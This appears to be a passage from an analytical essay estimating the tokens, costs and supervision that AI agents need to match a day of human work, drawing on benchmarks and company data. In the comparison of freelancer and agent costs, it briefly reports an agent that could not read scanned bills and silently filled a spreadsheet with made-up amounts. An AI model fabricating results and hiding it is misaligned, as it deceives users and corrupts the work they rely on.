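Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that we should expect a constant rate for tasks within a model's reach. A bigger task contains more work for both an agent and a person, so the agent's cost stays at the same fraction of the human's. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, provides some support for this. It found that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so a task may have something like a characteristic token count.

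Near the limit of what a model can do, the cost rises much faster. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that human contestants in programming competitions improved faster the longer they worked on a problem. Agents improved quickly at first and then slowed down, until they would have done better to start again several times and keep the best result. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether models' ability to complete longer tasks hides a rising cost for each hour of human work they replace.

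METR (2026) sets out when a single exchange rate exists. Let $s_H(x)$ be the score a human reaches by spending $x$, and $s_A(x)$ the score an agent reaches. Tokens convert into human work at a fixed rate only if

$$s_A(x) = s_H(kx)$$

for some constant $k$ and every level of spending. If $k$ is 10, for example, a dollar spent on the agent always achieves as much as ten dollars of human work, however much has already gone into the task. When the agent's curve flattens sooner than the human's, $k$ depends on the size of the budget.

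The curves seem to have different shapes in AI research. METR (2026) tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then let the models work on the problem independently and looked for the budget at which a person would have made as much progress for the same money.

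For the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that budget was at most about $3,000, the price of 20 hours of human work. With larger budgets, people achieved more. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, so no number of their tokens equaled a day of human work on this problem.

Even if an agent beats a person with a budget of $1,000, running it twice may not beat a person with $2,000. METR explains that an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement will use them up, so a second run will find little that the first did not. Ten million tokens may therefore be worth a day of work on a new problem and almost nothing on one where agents have already done what they can. Newer models have come out since the test and may keep finding improvements for longer.

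The NanoGPT result is also a poor guide to token use, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The agents had four servers of H100s available at all times and probably used them wastefully. But METR judged that making the runs cheaper would not dramatically change the crossing point.

### Counting the failures

Several of these measurements cover only successful runs, and AISI's comparison takes the cheapest success that any model achieved. An employer also pays for the attempts that fail. If an attempt uses $k$ tokens and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of tokens per success is

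$$\frac{k}{p}$$

when the agent can keep trying independently. An agent that uses 5 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time needs 10 million on average. Someone also has to recognise which attempts succeeded, and the formula doesn't include that work.

Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones, because an agent that can't solve a task often keeps going until its budget runs out. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't. Including failed attempts, the total was $838 per solved task. If token use is proportional to cost, counting only the successful attempts would underestimate the tokens in a worker-day, and overestimate the number of workers, by a factor of about eight.

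A firm could avoid much of this by stopping runs sooner. Across all the models on the benchmark, the first hour of work produced 58% of the solutions for 18% of the spending. Stopping every run at that point would have cut the cost per solution by more than two-thirds, but it would also have lost the other 42% of solutions, presumably including those to many of the hardest tasks.

People's failures cost money too, so a fair comparison counts failures on both sides. The 16 hours of human work behind each NanoGPT improvement already include them. Contributors said most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The times for METR's and AISI's tasks, by contrast, describe how long a task takes a skilled person, so an estimator who adds an agent's failed runs to $d$ should also ask how often that person would fail.

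## The extra tokens that agents spend

An agent fixing a bug might need to read 100,000 tokens of code and test results and write 30,000, but process 5 million by the time it finishes. The difference is agent overhead, the tokens beyond what a single direct attempt would need. Agents use these extra tokens to reread the task's history, retry what failed, check results and coordinate with other agents. Supervising agents also takes tokens and people's time.

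Whether to add overhead depends on how the tokens per worker-day were estimated. The measurements of 3 million to 30 million cover whole runs, so they already include rereading and tool output, and adjusting them for overhead would count those tokens twice. Most of them leave out failed runs, though. A figure based on human thinking speed includes no overhead, and neither figure includes the supervisor's time.

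### Rereading a growing history

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to its history: 300 that the agent writes and 700 that a tool returns. The agent reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. In total it reads

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 1{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 5.05 \text{ million}$$

tokens and writes 30,000, a ratio of almost 170 to 1. Reading grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that took 200 steps would write twice as much but read four times as much.

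Real agents can have even higher ratios. On *NatureBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on problems from papers in Nature journals, GPT-5.5 read an average of 8.25 million tokens per task and wrote 31,900, a ratio of about 260 to 1. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains. The engineers' median call to an agent's model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

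Agents also take unnecessary steps. In OSWorld-Human, the study behind 01.me's figures for ordinary desktop software, they took up to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. If every step adds the same amount to the history, the number of tokens read grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so these agents would read up to about 7 times as many tokens as necessary. Later steps could also take three times as long as early ones.

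### What caching saves

With caching, the model processes each token in full only once. In the example, that is 100,000 tokens of fresh input, and the other 4.95 million come from the cache. The table prices both using a January 2026 price list in *Don't Break the Cache* (2026). The models on the list are no longer the newest, but the price ratios matter more here.

| | Tokens | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
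|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 100,000 | $0.18 | $0.38 |
| Cached input | 4.95 million | $0.87 | $1.49 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.42 | $0.45 |
| Total with caching | 5.08 million | $1.46 | $2.31 |
| Total without caching | 5.08 million | $9.26 | $15.60 |

Caching cuts the bill by about 85% but doesn't change the number of tokens, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out. Even at a tenth of the normal input price, cached tokens are the largest item on the bill because there are so many of them.

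This contradicts 01.me's assumption that input costs roughly nothing. The post's revenue check counts only an agent's output, which costs $864 a month at $15 per million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same output price, but output makes up only a fifth of its bill in the example. At that ratio, an agent would cost about $4,400 a month in total, and the same revenue would pay for 1.7 million agents instead of 8.7 million.

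Prices include profit, so they don't prove that cached tokens use this much of the hardware. But reading cached tokens takes a lot of memory bandwidth. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a history of 100,000 tokens takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. The hardware reads all of it for each new token, so writing the 300 tokens of the last step means moving about a terabyte of data. The assumption affects 01.me's hardware estimate less than its revenue estimate, because the output per server assumed in the hardware estimate is only about three times what Epoch AI's results imply for agents with long histories.

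Providers also don't keep the cache for long. Khailo (2026), in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, resent the same long inputs after pauses of different lengths. Anthropic's cache was gone soon after 5 minutes, DeepSeek's after about 10 and OpenAI's after about 30, while Google's was unpredictable after a pause of any length. An agent that waits six minutes for a test to finish may have to process its whole history again, which on Anthropic's models costs 12.5 times as much as reading it from the cache. Ten such pauses, spread evenly over the 100 steps, would add about $1.90 to the $2.31.

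An agent can prevent this by resending its history every four minutes during a pause. Khailo calculates that on Anthropic's models, this is cheaper than starting over for pauses of up to 46 minutes. But if every agent did it, idle agents' histories would fill the memory that working agents need. Khailo expects providers to respond by charging for storage. Google already charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour for one type of cache. At that price, keeping a history of 100,000 tokens for an hour costs as much as everything the agent writes in the Claude example.

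### Tool output

A long tool result adds the most tokens when it arrives early, because the agent rereads it at every later step. A 10,000-token test log that arrives at step 10 adds about 900,000 tokens of rereading by step 100, compared with 100,000 if it arrives at step 90.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* traced one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding task and found that the cost of a step jumped when the agent opened new files or ran tests. Some of this reading is unnecessary. About half of the less efficient models' actions on files repeated an earlier action on the same file.

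Agents can shorten their history through compaction, which replaces old steps with a summary. If the agent in the example did this every 20 steps, with a summary of 2,000 tokens, it would read about 1.3 million tokens instead of 5 million. This would cut the bill at Claude's prices by only about 40%, because most of the tokens saved would be cheap cached ones. According to OpenAI, combining compaction with keeping the model's earlier reasoning made GPT-5.6 more efficient and more successful on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

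Cutting too many tokens can raise the cost of a task. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool output increased the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Failed attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, that attempts are independent, and that recognising a failure costs nothing. Let $E$ be the expected number of attempts until one succeeds. There is always a first attempt, and with probability $1 - p$ it fails and leaves the agent where it started, so

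$$E = 1 + (1 - p)E \quad \text{and therefore} \quad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI measured how often its own researchers' agents succeed. The success rates below come from that paper and are some of the best data on $p$ for real work. Task lengths are estimates of the time a person would need.

| Work | Success without help | Expected attempts |
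|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, March | 23% | 4.3 |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, October | 46% | 2.2 |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, March | 13% | 7.7 |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, October | 35% | 2.9 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.3 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 2.9 |
| Writing code for running models | 25% | 4.0 |

If attempts took the same number of tokens in October as in March, higher success rates alone would have cut the tokens per finished task by roughly half for the shorter tasks and by more than 60% for the longer ones. Some of the improvement in success rates may be due to researchers changing which tasks they give to agents, a possibility OpenAI warned about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

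The formula is least reliable when some tasks are beyond the agent. A success rate of 46% could mean that every task works about half the time, or that 46% of tasks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an agent that gives up after three attempts makes

$$\frac{0.46 \times 1 + 0.54 \times 3}{0.46} \approx 4.5$$

attempts per success, and the extra attempts achieve nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between. When *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* gave eight models 500 software tasks, all eight solved 230 of them and all eight failed on 100.

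Token use also varies between attempts by the same model at the same task. The largest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and the larger runs were no more accurate than those in the middle. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none could solve than on the 230 that all could. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2, so some models are much worse than others at stopping when they can't solve a task.

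Dividing the work into smaller pieces can reduce retries. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after adjusting for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. A three-hour task split into 12 pieces of 15 minutes would need about 1.25 attempts per piece, instead of 2.2 for the whole task. But someone would have to divide up the task, check 15 results rather than two or three, and put the pieces together.

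### Checking the work

Agents do some of the checking themselves. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that testing and verification took up 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's steps. These steps come late in a task, when the history is long, so their share of the tokens may be higher.

Companies may also run a second model to watch for unsafe behaviour. OpenAI says this monitoring can take about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. If every attempt were monitored, the 2.2 attempts would take as much computing power as about 2.6 unmonitored ones.

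Automatic tests take little effort to run but miss many problems. In an early example, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR found that this figure overstated how much of the work was usable. Code can pass every test and still lack documentation or be too hard to maintain.

When a person checks the agent's work, the checking can take more time than the agent saves. Suppose reviewing each attempt at a three-hour task takes half an hour. At 2.2 attempts per success, the reviewer spends about 65 minutes on each finished task, so the agent saves less than two of the three hours. If each review took 80 minutes or more, the agent would save almost no time.

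Missed errors make the retry rate look better than it is. Suppose that the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the reviewer wrongly accepts one in ten of its failures. The reviewer then accepts 51.4% of attempts, and the agent seems to need only 1.9 attempts per task. But about a tenth of the accepted work is wrong. If repairing each mistake later costs as much as ten attempts, the true cost is

$$\frac{1 + 0.054 \times 10}{0.514} \approx 3.0$$

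attempts per correct result. Mistakes like these do get through. OpenAI's researchers said that work that looked finished could need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### Coordination between agents

Agents that work together use extra tokens to read instructions and each other's results, and several may read the same files. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and that its research system, in which a lead agent divides a question among several others, used about 15 times as many. Overhead accounts for only part of the difference, because the system also searched more sources.

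In a larger example, Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw and works at OpenAI, ran 100 coding agents at the same time for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That is about 200 million tokens per agent per day. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens, as one would expect from agents with long histories.

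At 3 million to 30 million tokens per worker-day, the 100 agents would have done the daily work of 670 to 6,700 people. That seems unlikely for a three-person project. The agents reviewed code, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate reports and wrote fixes, and they could keep scanning whether or not there was anything to find. The worker-day figures come from tasks with a definite end, so applying them to agents that run continuously may greatly overstate how much the agents achieve.

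### Supervision and the growth in spending

Many of the longer tasks that agents complete still need a person's help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes.

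In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) treats these interventions as defects. He reasons that if half the work needs help, two night shifts of agent time yield only one shift of finished work. But these tasks did succeed, and an intervention might take a minute or an hour. His figure also leaves out the tasks that failed altogether. Hours of supervision per finished task would be a better measure, but OpenAI has not published that figure.

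Even light supervision adds up across a large workforce. If each of Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers needed half an hour of human attention a day, OpenAI or its customers would need about 440,000 full-time supervisors.

The JetBrains survey suggests that supervising agents takes time, but usually less than the agents save. Technical staff reported that coding agents saved them a median of 10 hours a week. When asked what lost them time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% mentioned writing instructions and steering the agent, and 18% mentioned checking its work. These are people's own estimates, and they leave out the time colleagues spend on AI-generated material, which averaged 1.6 hours a week among those who had to deal with it.

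At OpenAI, spending on agents has grown much faster than the amount of code each contributor ships. According to Tunguz, the median researcher used $14 of tokens a day in late March, more than $600 by mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is about a 170-fold increase in seven months. The top 10% of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day in October.

Agents' running time has also grown quickly. In August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays, each of eight hours, for every day of human work. By October, they were using 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. That is about 8 per working day. But an agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, not how much it gets done, so this is not the same as giving each researcher eight extra colleagues.

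Finished work is harder to measure. Agents' output for a typical member of the research staff rose 124-fold between December and August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The amount of code each active contributor ships has risen only several-fold, even compared with the years before 2025. Epoch AI estimated how long each contribution to Codex's own code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By that estimate, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

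JetBrains shows the same pattern. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code). Agarwal and colleagues also cite a company that doubled its code output while its AI spending rose at least 20-fold.

Some of the extra tokens go to useful work that never appears as code. In 89% of their reports on coding agents, JetBrains staff said they had used the agent that week for something other than coding, such as analysing data or planning. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two-fifths of token use did not vary with the number of commits, but their data can't separate this kind of useful work from overhead. The engineers in their study chose how much to use agents, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company doubled everyone's token budget.

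### Newer models and longer tasks

Some models use fewer tokens than others for the same task. On the 500 software tasks, GPT-5 used over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2, and the gap remained on tasks that all the models solved. Models can also adjust their token use to the difficulty of a request. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI released in September 2025, used 90% fewer tokens on simple requests but twice as many on hard ones, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI ships GPT-5 Codex model as coding agent usage grows 10x* (2025).

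Total use can rise anyway, because people give better models harder work. At JetBrains, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used a newly released model. The model may have been less efficient, or the engineers may have given it harder tasks.

Businesses are also moving to larger models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that requests per business user to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models rose only 1.4-fold. Larger models generally take more chip time per token, so this shift can reduce the number of agents the world's chips can run even if each agent uses no more tokens.

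## Converting tokens into salaries

In March 2026, The Neuron estimated that the world's chips could run about 1,300 autonomous agents, while 01.me estimated 6.8 million, more than 5,000 times as many. Much of the difference arises because The Neuron divided by the number of tokens an employer could buy for a worker's salary, rather than the number an agent needs for a day of work.

The newsletter gave each agent a budget of $200,000 a year. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 20 billion tokens. For the supply, it assumed that the world produces 55 million tokens a second, that half of this goes to inference, and that 3% of the inference goes to autonomous work. That leaves 825,000 tokens a second, or 26 trillion a year, so

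$$\frac{26 \text{ trillion tokens}}{20 \text{ billion tokens per agent}} = 1{,}300 \text{ agents}$$

The supply figure of 55 million tokens a second is much too low, since Google's models alone were probably generating more than twice that by May. It may assume 27.5 gigawatts of data centres producing 2 million tokens a second per gigawatt, a rate that fits older chips. A realistic supply would raise the number of full-time workers in proportion.

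The budget of 20 billion tokens is a separate problem because it comes to 80 million a day over 250 working days, while most of the tasks measured in 2026 took between 3 million and 30 million tokens per worker-day.

### Huang's remark about token budgets

The Neuron started from a remark Jensen Huang made in his keynote at Nvidia's GTC conference on 16 March. According to Nvidia's transcript, Huang said he could "totally imagine" that every engineer at the company would need an annual token budget. Engineers would earn a few hundred thousand dollars in base pay, and he would give them "probably half of that on top of it as tokens" to make them ten times as productive. He also said job candidates in Silicon Valley had begun to ask how many tokens came with a job.

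Munis (2026), writing in Fortune, quotes the remark in nearly the same words. Munis also reports that Huang said days later that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He gave no reason for choosing half. Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens, so it benefits when other employers adopt the same rule.

The remark is genuine, but Huang was talking about tokens that an engineer would get on top of their pay to help them work, not about an autonomous agent. Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) reports that he made the same point to financial analysts that week, when he compared tokens to the laptop that a new engineer gets on the first day.

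Huang's numbers, taken literally, give a much higher count than The Neuron's. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000, gets $200,000 in tokens and does the work of ten. The engineer would do one person's work without the tokens, so the tokens add the work of nine people, at about $22,000 each. The 1,300 budgets of $200,000 would then add the work of 11,700 engineers.

Munis quotes a similar claim from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and is 5 to 10 times as productive. The tokens would then do the work of 4 to 9 extra engineers for the price of one, though this is an executive's impression of a single exceptional employee.

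In both examples agents assist an engineer, and replacing the engineer could take more tokens or fewer. The engineer decides what is worth doing, notices when an agent has misunderstood, and knows things about the project that nobody has written down. An agent on its own might use many more tokens to work these things out, or might fail however many it used. It might also use far fewer, because it would only have to do one engineer's work rather than nine.

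### Why cheaper tokens lower the count

If $S$ is the yearly salary, $p$ the price of a token and $T$ the number of tokens available per year, each agent gets $S/p$ tokens. The number of agents is

$$W_S = \frac{T}{S/p} = \frac{pT}{S}$$

The numerator of the last fraction, price times quantity, is the revenue from selling the tokens, so the method divides token revenue by a salary. In The Neuron's case, 26 trillion tokens at $10 per million bring in $260 million, which would pay 1,300 salaries of $200,000.

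If the price of tokens halves while the supply and the salary stay the same, the calculated number of agents also halves, even though each agent has become cheaper to run. This is because each agent gets as many tokens as the whole salary can buy, so at half the price it gets twice as many tokens for the same job.

The table applies different prices to The Neuron's 26 trillion tokens. The last two columns assume that a worker-day takes 10 million tokens, or 2.5 billion for a year of 250 working days.

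| Price per million tokens | Tokens that $200,000 buys | Agents, by salary | Worker-equivalents, by tokens needed | Yearly token cost of each worker-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 2.5 billion | 10,400 | 10,400 | $200,000 |
| $25 | 8 billion | 3,250 | 10,400 | $62,500 |
| $10 | 20 billion | 1,300 | 10,400 | $25,000 |
| $1 | 200 billion | 130 | 10,400 | $2,500 |

The number of workers that the tokens can match doesn't depend on the price. The salary method gives the same answer only at $80 per million tokens, where an agent costs as much as the person. In general, if a year of work takes $D$ tokens, the two counts differ by the factor

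$$\frac{W_S}{T/D} = \frac{pD}{S}$$

which is the agent's running cost divided by the salary. If an agent costs a tenth as much as a person, the salary method finds a tenth of the workers.

That factor would be close to 1 if agents could do an entire job as well as people and chips were scarce, because employers would bid against each other until an agent cost almost as much as the person it replaced. Actual prices are far lower. SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $0.99 per million tokens for its analysts' agents, because most of the tokens were cached. That is close to the last row of the table, so a realistic price would cut The Neuron's estimate to about 130 agents.

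### How an agent's cost compares with a person's

Several studies have compared the cost of people and agents on the same tasks, which gives a rough value for the correction. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers for 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data, designing a logo and building a web page. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. An open-source agent cost $0.94 on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4, both of which are now old models.

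These are costs per attempt, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. If the Claude agent succeeded half the time, each success would cost $4.78, still a fifth of what a freelancer charged. Finding the failures could cost more than running the agent. When one agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. If a person spent $2.50 worth of time checking each attempt, each success would cost almost $10, or about 40% of what a freelancer charged.

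*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and 220 tasks from 44 occupations. It valued each task by multiplying the time an expert had taken to do it by the median wage in that occupation. An AI system's work counted for the full value if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the expert's, and for nothing otherwise. GLM 5.2, an open model, produced work worth an average of $74.19 per task at an average cost of $1.92, including the tasks it failed.

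The advantage was much smaller when the experts also used AI. They finished about 23% faster, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often. Its net value fell by 70%, which implies its work was worth about $24 per task.

| Comparison | Human cost or wage value | Agent cost | Human ÷ agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 computer tasks, GPT-4o | $24.79 | $0.94 | 26 |
| 16 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 | $24.79 | $2.39 | 10 |
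| RE-Bench, eight hours of AI research | $1,855 | $123 | 15 |
| 220 professional tasks, GLM 5.2 against experts alone | $74.19 | $1.92 | 39 |
| The same tasks, against experts using AI | about $24 | $1.92 | 12 |

On tasks like these, dividing spending by salaries would therefore undercount the work by a factor of roughly 10 to 40. The correction is probably smaller in practice, because the agent costs exclude the time people spend checking the results. In the study of 220 tasks, the AI judge also agreed with human experts in only 23 of the 32 comparisons they both made.

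Zeinali and colleagues also show why spending is a poor measure of work. Another open model, Qwen3.6-27B, cost $4.12 per task, more than twice as much as GLM 5.2, but its work was worth slightly less, at about $68. A count based on spending would credit Qwen with twice as many workers as GLM 5.2.

### Dividing revenue by an agent's running cost

01.me also starts from money, but divides it by the cost of running an agent. Its revenue check divides AI providers' revenue of $7.5 billion a month ($90 billion a year) by $864, the monthly price of one agent's output tokens from GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result is 8.7 million agents.

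The same $90 billion would pay only 450,000 salaries of $200,000. The two counts differ by a factor of 19 because a monthly salary of $16,667 is about 19 times the monthly bill of $864. That factor is within the studies' range of 10 to 40, though this may be partly luck, since the $864 leaves out cached input.

The full gap between 8.7 million and The Neuron's 1,300 is a factor of about 6,700, which is the product of three smaller factors. Using a salary instead of a running cost accounts for a factor of 19. Another factor of 67 arises because The Neuron allocates only 1.5% of all tokens to autonomous work, while 01.me treats all of the revenue as if it paid for agents. The remaining factor of 5 is the ratio of $90 billion to the $17 billion that The Neuron's whole supply would bring in at $10 per million tokens.

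The allocation is the largest part, and both values for it are extreme. Much of the $90 billion pays for chat subscriptions and other services, so not all of it can go to agents. But 3% of inference looks low for a year in which companies used coding agents on a large scale.

01.me holds revenue fixed, so cheaper tokens mean a larger supply and more agents. The same revenue would buy 5.2 million agents at the price of Claude Opus 4.6 ($25 per million output tokens) and 310 million at the price of DeepSeek V3.2 ($0.42). Cheaper tokens lower The Neuron's count because it holds the supply of tokens fixed, so a lower price reduces revenue.

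A fixed revenue can therefore pay for more tokens than the chips can produce. The 310 million agents would produce an average of 6.8 billion tokens a second, slightly more than all the GB200 and GB300 racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce with 25,000-token inputs. 01.me rejects this result on the grounds that the model is not capable enough for the work, but any count based on revenue should also be checked against the hardware.

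### Using prices to measure chip time

Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses token and chip rental prices instead of salaries. On METR's software tasks, about $80 of tokens did work that took people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of human work took about half an H100-hour.

Milkweed then takes Epoch AI's estimate that the Nvidia chips installed at the end of 2024 were equivalent to 4 million H100s. If all of them ran models, they would do

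$$\frac{4 \text{ million H100-hours per hour}}{0.5 \text{ H100-hours per hour of work}} = 8 \text{ million}$$

hours of human work every hour. Milkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could replace only about 1% of them, even if it could do every part of their jobs.

However, the chips can run around the clock, so their output equals that of 34 million employees working 40-hour weeks, or about 3% of the total.

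The half hour comes from dividing one price by another, so profit margins in either price distort it. If half of the $6 were the model provider's margin, the chips would account for $3, or a quarter of an H100-hour, and the count would double to 16 million. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 would pay for two H100-hours, and the count would fall to 2 million. Milkweed's figure also covers only tasks that models could already do reliably.

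Even so, the result is close to Epoch AI's. At half an H100-hour per hour of work, an eight-hour worker-day takes 4 H100-hours. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference could therefore supply 2.9 million worker-days each day, compared with Epoch AI's median of 7 million. Both estimates use METR's tasks, so they share some evidence, but Milkweed's doesn't require knowing how many tokens a chip can produce or how large the model is.

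### Cost, price and value

These methods give different answers partly because they measure different sums of money. The cost of an agent's work is the money spent on the chips, buildings and electricity that run the agent. The price is what the customer pays, and the value is what the finished work is worth to the customer. A salary is a rough guide to value, and only if the agent does everything the employee would have done.

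01.me estimates how these amounts build up for a single agent. Making the chips costs $60 a month, and power and facilities add $65. Nvidia, the cloud company, the model provider and the software company each add a margin, so the customer pays $2,950 a month, about 24 times the original $125. Applying the post's margins to $125 gives about $2,300, so the final figure is probably a little too high. The table divides the same $7.5 billion of monthly revenue by four of the amounts.

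| What the divisor measures | Amount per month | Agents that $7.5 billion would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of chips, power and facilities | $125 | 60 million |
| Price of the output tokens | $864 | 8.7 million |
| Price of finished software | $2,950 | 2.5 million |
| A $200,000 salary | $16,667 | 450,000 |

The second row is the most consistent, because the $90 billion is mostly what model and cloud providers charge, and the token price is charged at the same stage. The first row shows how many agents customers could afford if every company sold at cost and enough chips existed.

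The price of a token can also change while its cost and value stay the same. Evans explains in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the price can settle anywhere between the seller's cost of supplying an extra token and its value to the buyer. In mid-2026, demand from software developers exceeded the supply of chips, and providers reportedly kept 40% to 50% of their inference revenue as gross margin. That margin does not cover the cost of training new models. If the shortage had doubled the price, The Neuron's method would have given twice as many agents for the same chips. If new data centres ended the shortage, the estimate could easily fall even though there were more chips.

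### What companies allow their employees to spend

Employers' token budgets give some idea of what they think tokens are worth. Most are well below half a salary. For daily limits, the yearly amounts in the table assume 250 working days.

| Employer | Spending per employee | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, median researcher | $2,400 a day (actual use at list prices) | $600,000 |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day, recently $300 | $50,000 |
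| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $36,000 for two tools |
| Workday and Stripe | about $2,000 a month | $24,000 |
| Tesla | $200 a week | $10,400 |
| Some other companies | $250 to $500 a month | $3,000 to $6,000 |

The figures for Apple and Tesla come from Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*. Those for Workday, Stripe and the other companies come from SemiAnalysis's conversations with more than 50 business customers, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026).

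Willison (2026) suggests that Uber's limit gives some indication of how much value the company gets from these tools. He compares the limit of $36,000 a year with median engineer pay of $330,000, which makes it about 11% of pay. According to SemiAnalysis, Uber introduced the limit after using up its annual budget for two coding agents in four months. Employees can ask to exceed it, so Uber may value an engineer's tokens at more than the limit.

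Employees may also spend less than their limit. Some Apple employees told Gurman that few of their colleagues used the full $300 a day. Apple was considering a further cut to $100 for some engineering teams, and to as little as $25 for some teams outside engineering. If engineers had spent up to the limit, the salary method would count the cut from $300 to $200 as losing a third of Apple's digital workers. But Apple was also telling some teams to use cheaper models or models that run on their own devices, so the amount of work done might hardly have changed.

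OpenAI is the exception in the table, but it doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If its gross margin is 40% to 50%, usage with a list price of $2,400 a day costs it about $1,200 to $1,440. It may also lose revenue if customers would have bought that capacity.

Meta's token use shows how poorly spending can reflect useful work. Its employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days in early 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calculates that this would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's prices, and perhaps $100 million or more with a discount. SemiAnalysis put the cost at $221 million. The $900 million figure is far too high for agents that mostly reread cached text, because it works out at $15 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged for output from its mid-priced models.

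Dividing these three amounts by a monthly salary of $16,667 gives 54,000, 6,000 and 13,000 workers for the same tokens. Even the smallest figure is more than four times The Neuron's worldwide count.

Much of this use may have achieved nothing. An internal leaderboard ranked Meta's heaviest users, and some employees left agents doing research for hours just to use up tokens, a practice that people in the industry call tokenmaxxing. The top user used about 280 billion tokens in the month, according to SemiAnalysis. The Neuron's method would count that rate of use as 168 digital workers, at 20 billion tokens a year each.

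Meta took the leaderboard down after the figures became public. In a later memo to about 6,000 employees, it warned that internal AI use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026, as The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports. It plans to introduce token budgets in 2027. Spending should reflect useful work more closely once employees have a reason to save tokens, so budgets from 2027 may be better evidence of that work than the bills from early 2026.

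### When a count in money is useful

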